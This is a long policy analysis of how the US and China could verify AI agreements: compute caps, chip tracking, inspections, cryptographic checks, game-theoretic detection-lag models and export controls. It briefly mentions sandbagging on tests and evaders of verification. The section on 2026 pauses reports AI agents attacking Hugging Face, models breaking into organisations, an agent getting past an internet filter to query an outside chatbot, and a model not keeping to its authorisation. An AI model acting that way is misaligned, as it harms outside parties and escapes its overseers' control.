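Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged how well states could verify several kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort. They thought states could already verifiably share knowledge about AI risks, if the sender accepted some danger of misuse. In their view, states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after the five years. For agreements on weapons that use AI, they expected the rating to rise only from "very limited" to "limited".

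Even the promise that looks easiest, to report AI incidents, depends on a government knowing about them. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. In China, several agencies share the job. A longer version of the article, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that many of China's best technical experts work at institutes with no power to demand a company's internal logs.

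Silence would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing happened, that the government never found out, or that it chose to say nothing. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that Beijing would withhold information after a major incident instead of explaining it. The other side would still notice some unreported incidents, because an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network leaves traces there, but it would probably never hear of an incident that stayed inside a laboratory.

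A promise to test models is hard to verify for different reasons. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but companies also use models that they never release. A dishonest company might recognise the tester's account and send its questions to a safer model. The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Why human control of weapons is so hard to check

Two drones can look identical even if one waits for an operator's approval before firing and the other doesn't, because the difference may be a few lines of software. An inspector who read the software wouldn't know if it was updated the next day, and there would be no inspectors during a war. The army could hand over its records of who approved each strike, but it could also falsify them.

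Harack and colleagues attribute the difficulty to both technical limits and politics. The devices move around, and armies use them for their most sensitive work. Monitoring data centres helps little, because a model that only has to recognise tanks may need very little computing power to train. Letting the enemy inspect a weapon would reveal how to defeat it.

A promise like the one Bessent described still has some value. Neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake, so each may keep the promise for its own reasons, but neither could rely on the other's compliance. A drone version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, with rules on how close armed drones may come to a ship, would be easier to check and would prevent some accidents.

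### Checking AI through its chips

Most plans for verifying limits on frontier AI focus on compute. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that stay in one place and use a lot of electricity, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Yonadav Shavit worked out the first detailed scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of the whole run. Inspectors would check the saved copies from a sample of chips against those records, while governments tracked chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

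Scher and Thiergart's 2024 survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools did not exist yet, but that physical inspections could often substitute for them. Another 2024 survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, proposed exercises in which one team tries to cheat and another tries to catch it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided the problem into four checks. The verifier has to confirm that

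- the declared training and use of models happened as declared,
- what the company declared complies with the rules,
- the declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and
- there are no large undeclared data centres.

A cheater will try to evade the weakest check. If the first three checks would each catch a violation nine times in ten, but a search would find a hidden site only three times in ten, the cheater will build a hidden site.

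Baker and colleagues propose using several independent methods for every check. If each method has a 40 per cent chance of success, two together have a 64 per cent chance and three have a 78 per cent chance. Two would be just enough to deter the secret weapons programme in the last section's example, where deterrence required a 60 per cent chance. The calculation assumes that one trick can't defeat several methods at once.

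### How big is a forbidden training run?

Suppose the two countries agree to ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum for an Nvidia H100, does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run at the limit would therefore take 2.9 million chip-days, or about 96 days at a site with 30,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw 42 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes.

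Researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. If efficiency triples every year, the same model soon needs a much smaller site.

| | Operations for the same model | Chips running for 96 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 42 MW |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 4.7 MW |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.6 MW |

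A fixed limit therefore stops working even if everybody obeys it. After one year, a company could legally train the model the agreement was meant to prevent, using a third of the permitted operations. To keep that model off limits, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and the sites they had to look for would shrink with each cut. Faster chips also let a violator do the same training run with fewer chips, although the cap still applies because the run needs just as many operations.

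Baker and colleagues concluded that no agreement is likely to hold back a given level of AI indefinitely. They thought verification could instead monitor the newest models while governments prepared defences against what those models can do. Rules on chip production could give governments more time to prepare, but would have drawbacks.

### A draft agreement with much lower limits

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty. They want to stop the development of AI much smarter than people until someone knows how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring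 for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would prohibit training a similar model in the same way. On the assumptions above, 300 chips using 0.4 megawatts could reach the banned level in 96 days, and one server with eight chips could reach the monitoring threshold in 36 days. Satellites would not pick out operations this small. The agreement therefore depends on finding nearly all the world's AI chips and moving them to monitored sites. To do this, MIRI's researchers would use intelligence agencies, police, sales records, surprise inspections and tips from insiders.

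They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which directly addresses the problem of rising efficiency. This restriction is the hardest to check, because a researcher can test an idea with only a modest number of chips. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing methods for checking such restrictions could also help people evade them.

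Scher and colleagues believe the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out today. That seems optimistic, because governments don't know where all the existing chips are. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the proposal's drawbacks, which include giving up the American lead, and don't expect governments to adopt the full agreement soon.

### Following chips from the factory

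Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so the best place to start counting them is the factory. Each chip can have a serial number, and each owner can report when it sells or moves one. Inspectors can then visit a random sample of data centres and check that the reported chips are there.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) studied checks that could be in place in about a year. Each check establishes where a chip is, who is using it, or what it is being used for. The Commerce Department, exporters or approved auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald designed the checks for American export controls but think they could also help monitor an international agreement.

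A chip's location is fairly easy to test if the chip can answer a timed message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. This can show that a chip is still in the right part of the world, but not which building it is in.

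Chips that have already disappeared are harder to deal with. Even on Epoch AI's lowest estimate, smugglers have brought into China the equivalent of nearly ten times as many chips as the example requires. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with helping to send servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Gaming chips could also be used to cheat, because the best are nearly as capable as chips made for AI. The two countries could include them in an agreement, which would mean inspecting ordinary consumers, or leave them out and accept some cheating.

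### Finding data centres from outside

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre needs a heavy power supply and cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph this equipment, and infrared sensors can detect the heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives 10,000 H100-equivalents as a size that outsiders can detect. This figure comes from a single analysis of public information. The analysis shows that detection is possible at that scale, but it doesn't establish how small a site would have to be to escape detection, and it provides little evidence about sites that their owners try to hide.

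The site in the example would start at three times that size, shrink to exactly that size after a year, and be well below it after two. A company could also split a run between several places. To be on the safe side, Harack and colleagues assumed that developers would soon be able to do this while losing very little efficiency.

Outside observation also can't show what a building is for. Many factories draw more than 42 megawatts, and a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one that serves videos. Electricity records would narrow the search, but state-owned companies run China's grid, so Washington would be relying on data from the government it was checking. These methods are most useful for catching a government that has left a large site off its declared list.

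### What can inspectors learn inside?

Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and look for cables that shouldn't be there. But as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

Some of those tools are already inside the chips. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a log. Confidential computing lets two parties use each other's data without seeing it. They encrypt their data and agree on a program that both have read, and the chip runs the program and releases only the result. An American tester could learn whether a Chinese model passed a test without obtaining the model or revealing the questions to its developer. Nvidia's recent chips support confidential computing, and Huawei has built or announced a version.

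The British AI Security Institute has piloted the use of confidential computing to run safety tests, working with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot is the closest thing to a working prototype, but the participants had no reason to deceive each other. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could hack current versions of the technology.

Separate devices beside the chips avoid some of this difficulty. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, and a sensor measures something physical, such as how much power the chips draw. Both can be added to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describe designs that would work even if neither country trusted the other's chips. These are still designs, and Baker and colleagues list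 how to analyse the copied data as an open research problem.

Power sensors have to be accurate because a violator can hide the forbidden run among a site's legal computing. A company with 300,000 chips could finish it in 96 days using a tenth of them. After a year of progress, it would need only about 3 per cent. Sensors that can account for a site's computing to within 5 per cent would detect the 10 per cent diversion but miss the 3 per cent one.

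### Did the declared run really take place?

Suppose a company declares that it used its chips all spring to train a harmless model. The verifier wants proof, but the company doesn't want to hand over its work.

During training, the network tap computes a short string from each batch of data that passes through it. Changing the data would change the string, but nobody can recover the data from the string. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The company later sends the full records to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the records match the strings, repeat parts of the training, and check that the results agree. They can also test the finished model. The data centre releases only a verdict on whether the company complied.

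The centre can check the run by repeating a random sample of it. Suppose it divides the run into 1,000 segments and the company has faked 50 of them. A random sample of 60 segments has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one fake. For the run in the example, repeating that sample takes about 1,800 chips for the same 96 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the extra computing costs about $8 million, against $139 million for the run itself.

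Repeating a run exactly is difficult because chips may add figures in a different order, so two honest runs of the same program can give slightly different numbers. The verifier must either make developers rewrite their software so that it always gives identical results, or accept small differences, which a cheater might exploit. Even a perfect match proves only that the declared run happened. Ruling out a second, undeclared run also requires the sensors or taps.

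### Insiders and spies

Training a frontier model involves hundreds of people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Inspectors could interview staff separately and compare their answers, and an agreement could protect and reward people who reported violations. Baker and colleagues think inspectors and governments could start using these methods with little preparation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection among its main mechanisms, and warns that self-reporting by companies can't replace outside oversight.

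Insiders can take years to come forward. It took 14 years for an insider to reveal to the West the scale of the cheating in the huge Soviet biological weapons programme. An engineer in China who told an international body about a state project would risk a long prison sentence, as would an American who disclosed a classified one. But a secret commercial project would probably leak sooner than a military one, because employees at many companies change jobs and chat with friends at rival firms.

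Intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites whether or not an agreement existed. They can intercept messages, recruit sources and break into networks, which makes them the best check on whether a government has declared everything. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could reliably keep track of what happens inside all of a rival's data centres. A government that found a violation this way might also keep quiet to protect its source.

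### How soon could any of this be ready?

| Method | Estimated lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, heat and power records | Available now | Small or disguised sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Short | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Checks on where exported chips are and who uses them | About a year | Missing chips and chips made in China |
| New devices beside chips | From several months | Mostly unbuilt, and untested against a determined state |
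| New features inside chips | Several years | Neither side can fully inspect the other's chips |

The estimates for devices come from Harack and colleagues, and the lower one is for a focused effort to design, build and install them. They thought a complete system for data centres would take a few years. Baker and colleagues gave no timeline for the technical methods, and thought states could get around them until researchers had made substantial progress. Both studies make success depend on work that had hardly begun in 2025. Harack and colleagues also left open how much the network devices would cost to deploy at scale.

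Shih and colleagues likewise say the available mechanisms vary in maturity. They group the mechanisms into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they see as complementary. They say that finding arrangements both countries accept will take further research and testing with officials and companies.

Sacks was therefore mostly right about the present. Neither country could verify a cap on training today without sending inspectors deep into the other's laboratories. His claim that verification is impossible was weaker, because the unsolved problems are in engineering and few people have been paid to work on them.

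### Secrets and suspicious chips

The transparency–security trade-off is severe for AI because a data centre may hold military or intelligence files as well as models worth stealing. Privacy-preserving methods are the most promising answer. According to Lawfare, they would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing the underlying data. But the neutral data centre would hold both countries' best models in one building, making it a major target for intelligence services. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspecting one doesn't expose the other. This is cheap while companies are still choosing sites.

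Neither government trusts chips designed in the other country. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip had a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. A built-in feature that sent information to Washington would confirm Beijing's suspicion, and Washington would be unlikely to accept Huawei's word about a Chinese one. Inspecting the chips doesn't settle the matter, because the only techniques that might reveal a finished chip's whole structure would destroy it. This is the best argument for separate verification devices. They can be simple enough to make with older technology, in a factory that both sides watch, and each side can take some apart to check them.

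China's own chips are also hard to track. The United States can follow Nvidia's chips because American companies and allies control the supply, but only Beijing can say how many chips Huawei makes and where they go. For now this is a small problem because Huawei's output is so far behind Nvidia's, but American export controls give China a reason to make more of its own chips. When Chinese companies buy chips at home instead of renting them in Malaysia, Washington can no longer count the chips they use. The November rule may therefore slow China down while making a later agreement harder to verify.

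The two countries would also have to agree on the standards a model must meet to pass. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, complains that American institutions write the standards for judging whether American companies' models are safe. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of services that companies offer to the public. But no Chinese rule gives independent evaluators an ongoing presence inside a laboratory during training, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. American law doesn't either. Even if both countries created such evaluators, each would still need a way to judge whether the other's were honest.

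### Models that anyone can download

China's open models make one part of verification easy, because American testers can download a model and study it for as long as they like without a neutral data centre. But a developer can't recall a model once it is published. If testers find a danger a week later, thousands of people already have copies, so a rule on testing open models has to require the tests before release.

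Publication also weakens a cap on training. Someone can improve a published model with far less computing than the original took, or use it to train a weaker model by distillation, so the finished model may be more capable than its last training run suggests. A rule could count all the computing that went into a model and the models it was built from, but inspectors would then have to trace the model's origins. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, and China rejects the charge.

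Beijing has been reluctant to give up open release. Trivium China Podcast describes open release as a geopolitical position, and says about 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, are built on Chinese ones. But *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported in July that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Closing them would make a testing rule easier to enforce, but it would also make the models harder for Americans to check.

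### A joint test

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has since recommended that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) also describes verification as a suitable subject for rivals to research together, because both gain from a method that works and neither has to reveal its best models to develop one.

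The United States and China could begin by testing verification on a few hundred ordinary chips in a neutral country, using an unimportant model. Engineers from both sides would install the taps and sensors, then one team would try to hide a second training run while the other tried to find it. The test would measure how often the devices catch a violation and how often they wrongly flag an honest operator. Any serious agreement would need both rates, and nobody has yet measured them between rival states.

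## Could an AI agreement survive a shift in the balance?

The United States and China would keep an AI agreement only while each expected to do worse by breaking it. A cheater keeps whatever it gains before the other side finds out, so the agreement's survival depends heavily on the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. It also depends on which country is stronger by then.

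### How quickly must each side catch the other?

In the one-shot pacing game, a government that can get 5 by racing alone will always race. But governments face this choice repeatedly, and a rival that discovers the cheating can respond. Suppose the two governments play the game every quarter and both start by pacing, but if either catches the other racing, both race from then on. The threat is believable because, against a rival that races, racing is worth 2 and pacing is worth 0.

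A government's payoff is R = 4 when both governments pace, T = 5 when it races alone and P = 2 when both race. The discount factor d is 0.9 per quarter, so a benefit a year away counts for about two-thirds as much as the same benefit today.

A government that keeps the agreement gets R every quarter, which is worth R / (1 − d), or 40. If the detection lag is L quarters, a cheater gets T in each of those quarters and P in every later one, which is worth

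T(1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + d^L × P / (1 − d).

Cheating does not pay if this is no more than R / (1 − d). Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is what a cheater gains per quarter until it is discovered, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls afterward. With these numbers the fraction is 1/3. 0.9 raised to the number of quarters of detection lag stays above 1/3 for 10 quarters but not for 11, so the agreement can hold with a lag of up to two and a half years. If racing alone is worth 7, the fraction rises to 3/5 and the maximum lag drops to four quarters.

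### When cheating wins a lasting lead

In the formula so far, the cheater is no better off than its victim once both are racing. With AI, the cheater might stay ahead because it has better models and can use them to build the next ones. In that case, its payoff once both are racing replaces P in the formula.

| Payoff from racing alone | Cheater's payoff after discovery | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
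| 5 | 2 | 10 quarters |
| 7 | 2 | 4 quarters |
| 7 | 3.5 | 1 quarter |
| 7 | 4 | None |

In the last row, racing from a lead is worth as much as the agreement was. The cheater loses nothing when its rival finds out, so any gain before then makes cheating worthwhile, and inspectors would have to stop the violation before it brought any benefit. Greater patience, with d at 0.97, raises the tolerable lag from 4 quarters to 16 in the second row and from 1 to 5 in the third, but it stays at zero in the last.

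Mearsheimer has this worry about arms deals, that by the time one side discovers the other's cheating, it may be too far behind to respond. Detecting a violation within even one quarter would be hard. The forbidden training run in the verification example took 96 days, so inspectors would have to find it by about the time it finished. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme from the West for 14 years, or 56 quarters.

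The payoffs are invented, and nobody knows which row describes AI. The game also assumes that cheating is always discovered after L quarters and that there are no false alarms. If there is a 5 per cent chance each quarter that a false alarm ends the agreement, future cooperation is worth less, and d effectively falls to 0.855. The tolerable lag then drops from 10 quarters to 7 in the first row and from 4 to 3 in the second. Fear that the next American president will abandon the agreement has the same effect. The governments could forgive a first offence, which would make a false alarm less damaging but cheating more attractive.

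The condition also shows only that pacing can last once it has started. Pacing may never start, because both governments will race if each expects the other to race from the first quarter.

### Which kind of agreement could adapt?

A power shift changes what each side would get in an open race. Suppose an open race would give the leader 2.5 a quarter and the follower 1.5, while an agreement that fixes the ratio between them would give the leader 5 and the follower 3. Racing while the other side complied would give the leader 8 or the follower 6. The leader will then comply if the other side would respond to cheating within five quarters, and the follower will comply if the response would come within three.

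Suppose the follower grows stronger, so that racing would give it 2.5 and the leader 1.5. The follower still prefers the agreement, but it will comply only if the lag is no more than one quarter, so inspections have to get faster well before the follower wants to leave. If the two sides instead raise the follower's share to 3.5 and cut the leader's to 4.5, the follower's tolerable lag returns to three quarters and the leader's stays at five. Adjusting the shares can therefore preserve an agreement through a shift that would otherwise break it. The 5:5:3 naval ratio had no such adjustment, and Japan left the treaty.

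Equal caps on training avoid the insult of a ratio that gives one country a lower limit, but they require the leader to give up more. If both countries had to stop at the level of today's best American models, an eight-month American lead would disappear in about eight months. The United States could still use far more AI than China, because it would have many more chips for running its models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one.

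Short-term agreements with regular reviews would let the two sides change the limits before either became badly dissatisfied. But if punishment lags cheating by two quarters, a government could cheat in the last two quarters without being punished under the agreement. The two sides could avoid this by renewing early, for example by extending a two-year agreement every year so that at least a year always remained.

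Stepwise limits, under which each side gives up a little and checks before giving up more, seem safer still, but they reduce the temptation to cheat less than one might expect. If every payoff is a tenth as large, the fraction in the formula stays the same. Small steps limit the damage from cheating, which makes a lasting lead less likely and lets each side learn about the other at little risk. They work badly if one step brings a sudden jump in power, like the mountain pass in Powell's argument. Full automation of AI research might be such a step.

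A limit could also apply to whichever country first reaches a dangerous level of AI capability. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a similar rule for American companies. The government would set thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and a company that crossed one would move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. In a treaty, such a rule would not need rewriting if China took the lead, though today it would restrict the United States first.

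Barbara Walter argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that peace deals in civil wars tend to fail unless an outside power promises to protect the side that disarms. No state is strong enough to give the United States or China that protection. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could refuse to supply a cheater with chips or the machines to make them, but Beijing would hardly trust them to punish Washington.

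That leaves retaliation by the victim, and the two countries have different means of retaliating. The United States could answer Chinese cheating by bringing its larger stock of chips back into use. China could not catch up that way, and would have to withhold rare earths or threaten sabotage of the kind MAIM describes. American cheating is therefore more likely to win a lasting lead. But American companies leak, and their employees have organised publicly in favour of pacing, so China might hear of American cheating sooner than the United States would hear of Chinese cheating.

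### Who has more reason to sign?

The side that expects to lose ground has more reason to want a limit, as Soviet leaders did when they sought limits on missile defences. But the two governments may disagree about which side that is. Both want a limit if each expects to lose ground, and neither does if each expects to gain.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argued that China had good reasons to refuse a slowdown. China was narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity much faster than the United States, so a slowdown would limit it just as its advantages were growing. In June, Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, had responded to Elon Musk's prediction that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027 by saying that it "won't take that long".

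America's November chip rule has made that confidence harder to sustain. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips provide another fifth. Tencent's president has said that its model training will slow, and Alibaba's chief executive has said that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Small developers are more exposed because they need new models to raise money.

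China's longer-term prospects depend on its own chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo said 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of AI memory that South Korean firms started shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

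If both governments expect the gap to widen for a few years and then narrow, Beijing should want a limit that starts soon and is short, while Washington should want one that starts later and lasts longer. An agreement that started early and lasted long would protect each side in the years it expected to be weaker. But it would face the commitment problem, because China would get its protection first and could leave once its chips had improved. Washington would have more reason to sign if it could offer China a larger share at that point, instead of relying on China's promise to stay within the original limits.

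### Slowing down within the lead

A country can also slow its AI development on its own. In September, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models without halting training. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that summer. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

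Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He argued that even "an extra year or two" for safety work could now greatly reduce the risk.

He also thought China set a limit on the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that pacing within democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he had already called the argument that China would jump ahead of a slower America "absolutely correct".

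If the American lead is eight months and Chinese developers keep their present speed, American companies working at two-thirds of their usual pace would lose four months of the lead each year and all of it in two years. That would give them eight extra months for safety work, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. On his own argument, democracies can't get the time he wants unless their lead grows or China also slows down.

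Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" through chip controls and measures against distillation, but this doesn't answer Qian's question of how large is large enough. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* which capabilities the United States has to lead in, and how China would react if Washington gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The second question is serious because, by the preventive-war argument, a large and sudden American gain could make waiting look dangerous to Beijing.

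Parrack thinks months are the wrong measure of a lead in AI. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once the two have equally good models. An American company that lost its lead could match Chinese progress with a fraction of its compute and use the rest to run AI. For example, if the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 left for running AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

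This is a good answer to the fear that losing a few months means losing everything, but it is weaker if a small lead in the best models can decide the outcome, for example by letting one side break into the other's networks. David Sacks seems closer to that view. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts".

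### Would China slow down too?

The arithmetic above assumes that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed. ChinaTalk challenged that assumption in December 2026, arguing that they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. If each month of American delay slowed Chinese progress by half a month, the lead would shrink only half as fast. An eight-month lead would then allow 16 months of delay, which is within the range Amodei wants.

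The analysis covers two ways of slowing down. In the first, the United States limits what companies can use to build models, such as compute or AI systems that do research. Better models need several times as much compute as earlier ones, so companies can give up a large share of their compute and lose only a modest amount of time. Based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of what compute is worth, cutting American compute by three-quarters would set companies back six and a half months, which is most of today's lead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that this kind of pacing would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

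In the second, companies keep improving their models but test them for longer before release. If they hold models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers wait six more months to learn from them. The balance might barely change, and the American lead could even grow. But as ChinaTalk acknowledges, this isn't pacing, because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. A company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, the danger that worries Amodei most.

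These estimates conflict with another part of Amodei's plan, the effort to stop distillation. OpenAI says its defences have cut its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If such defences work, the American lead should grow, but Chinese developers would learn less from American models, so a later American slowdown would slow China less. Washington therefore shouldn't count fully on both a longer lead and China's dependence.

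The estimates also come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI takes over much of it, an unrestricted Chinese developer might speed up sharply once it reached the level at which American companies had chosen to hold back. Stolen models could have the same effect. Parrack warns that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state, and he lists time to fix this among the benefits of pacing. ChinaTalk makes a good case that American pacing would slow China somewhat, but nobody has tested how much.

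### The pauses of 2026

American companies slowed some of their work in 2026 without a treaty requiring it. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a hacking test, attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its latest models' trial-and-error training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

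Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped outside hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had software tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported.

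None of these decisions depended on what Chinese companies were doing. In the pacing game, the incidents made racing less valuable to the company, so stopping was better even if every rival continued. A treaty, by contrast, has to work when each side wants to go faster and holds back only because the other does. The pauses also lasted weeks, not the year or more that Amodei wants, so they used up little of the American lead.

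Two companies had already slowed down, though only briefly and because their own systems had misbehaved. This counts against one Chinese reading of the debate. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said after those slowdowns that "no company will actually slow down" and that all of them wanted others to do so, according to *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that was relaying Global Times.

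Parrack goes further, arguing that failed runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might have been just as fast overall. He may be right, but he assumes that slower work would have prevented the incidents, and one company's experience over one summer can't establish that.

Voluntary restraint is also hard to sustain. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, but he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

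### Do export controls help or hurt?

In his second essay, published in November, Amodei recommends coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Fist and colleagues agree that a longer American lead would allow more time to manage the risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

The game supports part of this. In the example with a leader and a follower, suppose chip controls raise the leader's payoff from an open race from 2.5 to 3.5 and cut the follower's from 1.5 to 0.5. The follower's tolerable lag rises from three to five quarters, because it has more to lose if the agreement collapses, while the leader's falls from five to three. Controls therefore make it easier to hold China to an agreement but harder to hold the United States to it. Washington might also see no need to sign one while it is pulling ahead.

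Controls also affect trust, because a government would restrict China's chips whether it wanted time to make AI safe or permanent dominance. Beijing therefore has little reason to believe the safety explanation, especially when the same essay proposes both pacing and tighter controls. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Global Times as calling it an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since cheap Chinese models compete with its own.

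In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepted that the case for controls might be sound, but thought that putting the Chinese threat first would deprive Western governments of the political room to negotiate. He cited a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats.

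The leverage may also fade as China replaces American chips. Beijing has already effectively blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had approved for sale, to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

Whether controls help therefore depends on whether Washington is willing to trade them. If it keeps them whatever China does, Beijing gains only safety and perhaps a slower American advance by accepting limits. If Washington offers to ease them in return for verified limits, Beijing has a further reason to agree. The offer would also be evidence that the United States isn't seeking permanent dominance, because a government with that aim would be reluctant to make it.

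Rented computing would suit such a trade better than chips sold to China. A chip in China keeps working after an agreement collapses, so a cheater gains more even after being caught. A supplier can cut off a customer in Malaysia at once and can see roughly how much computing it uses, so cheating would be detected sooner. Chinese companies might dislike depending on access that Washington could withdraw, and training on their own chips would still need separate checks. But BIS already decides which overseas data centres may serve large Chinese customers, so Washington could test the idea without a new treaty.
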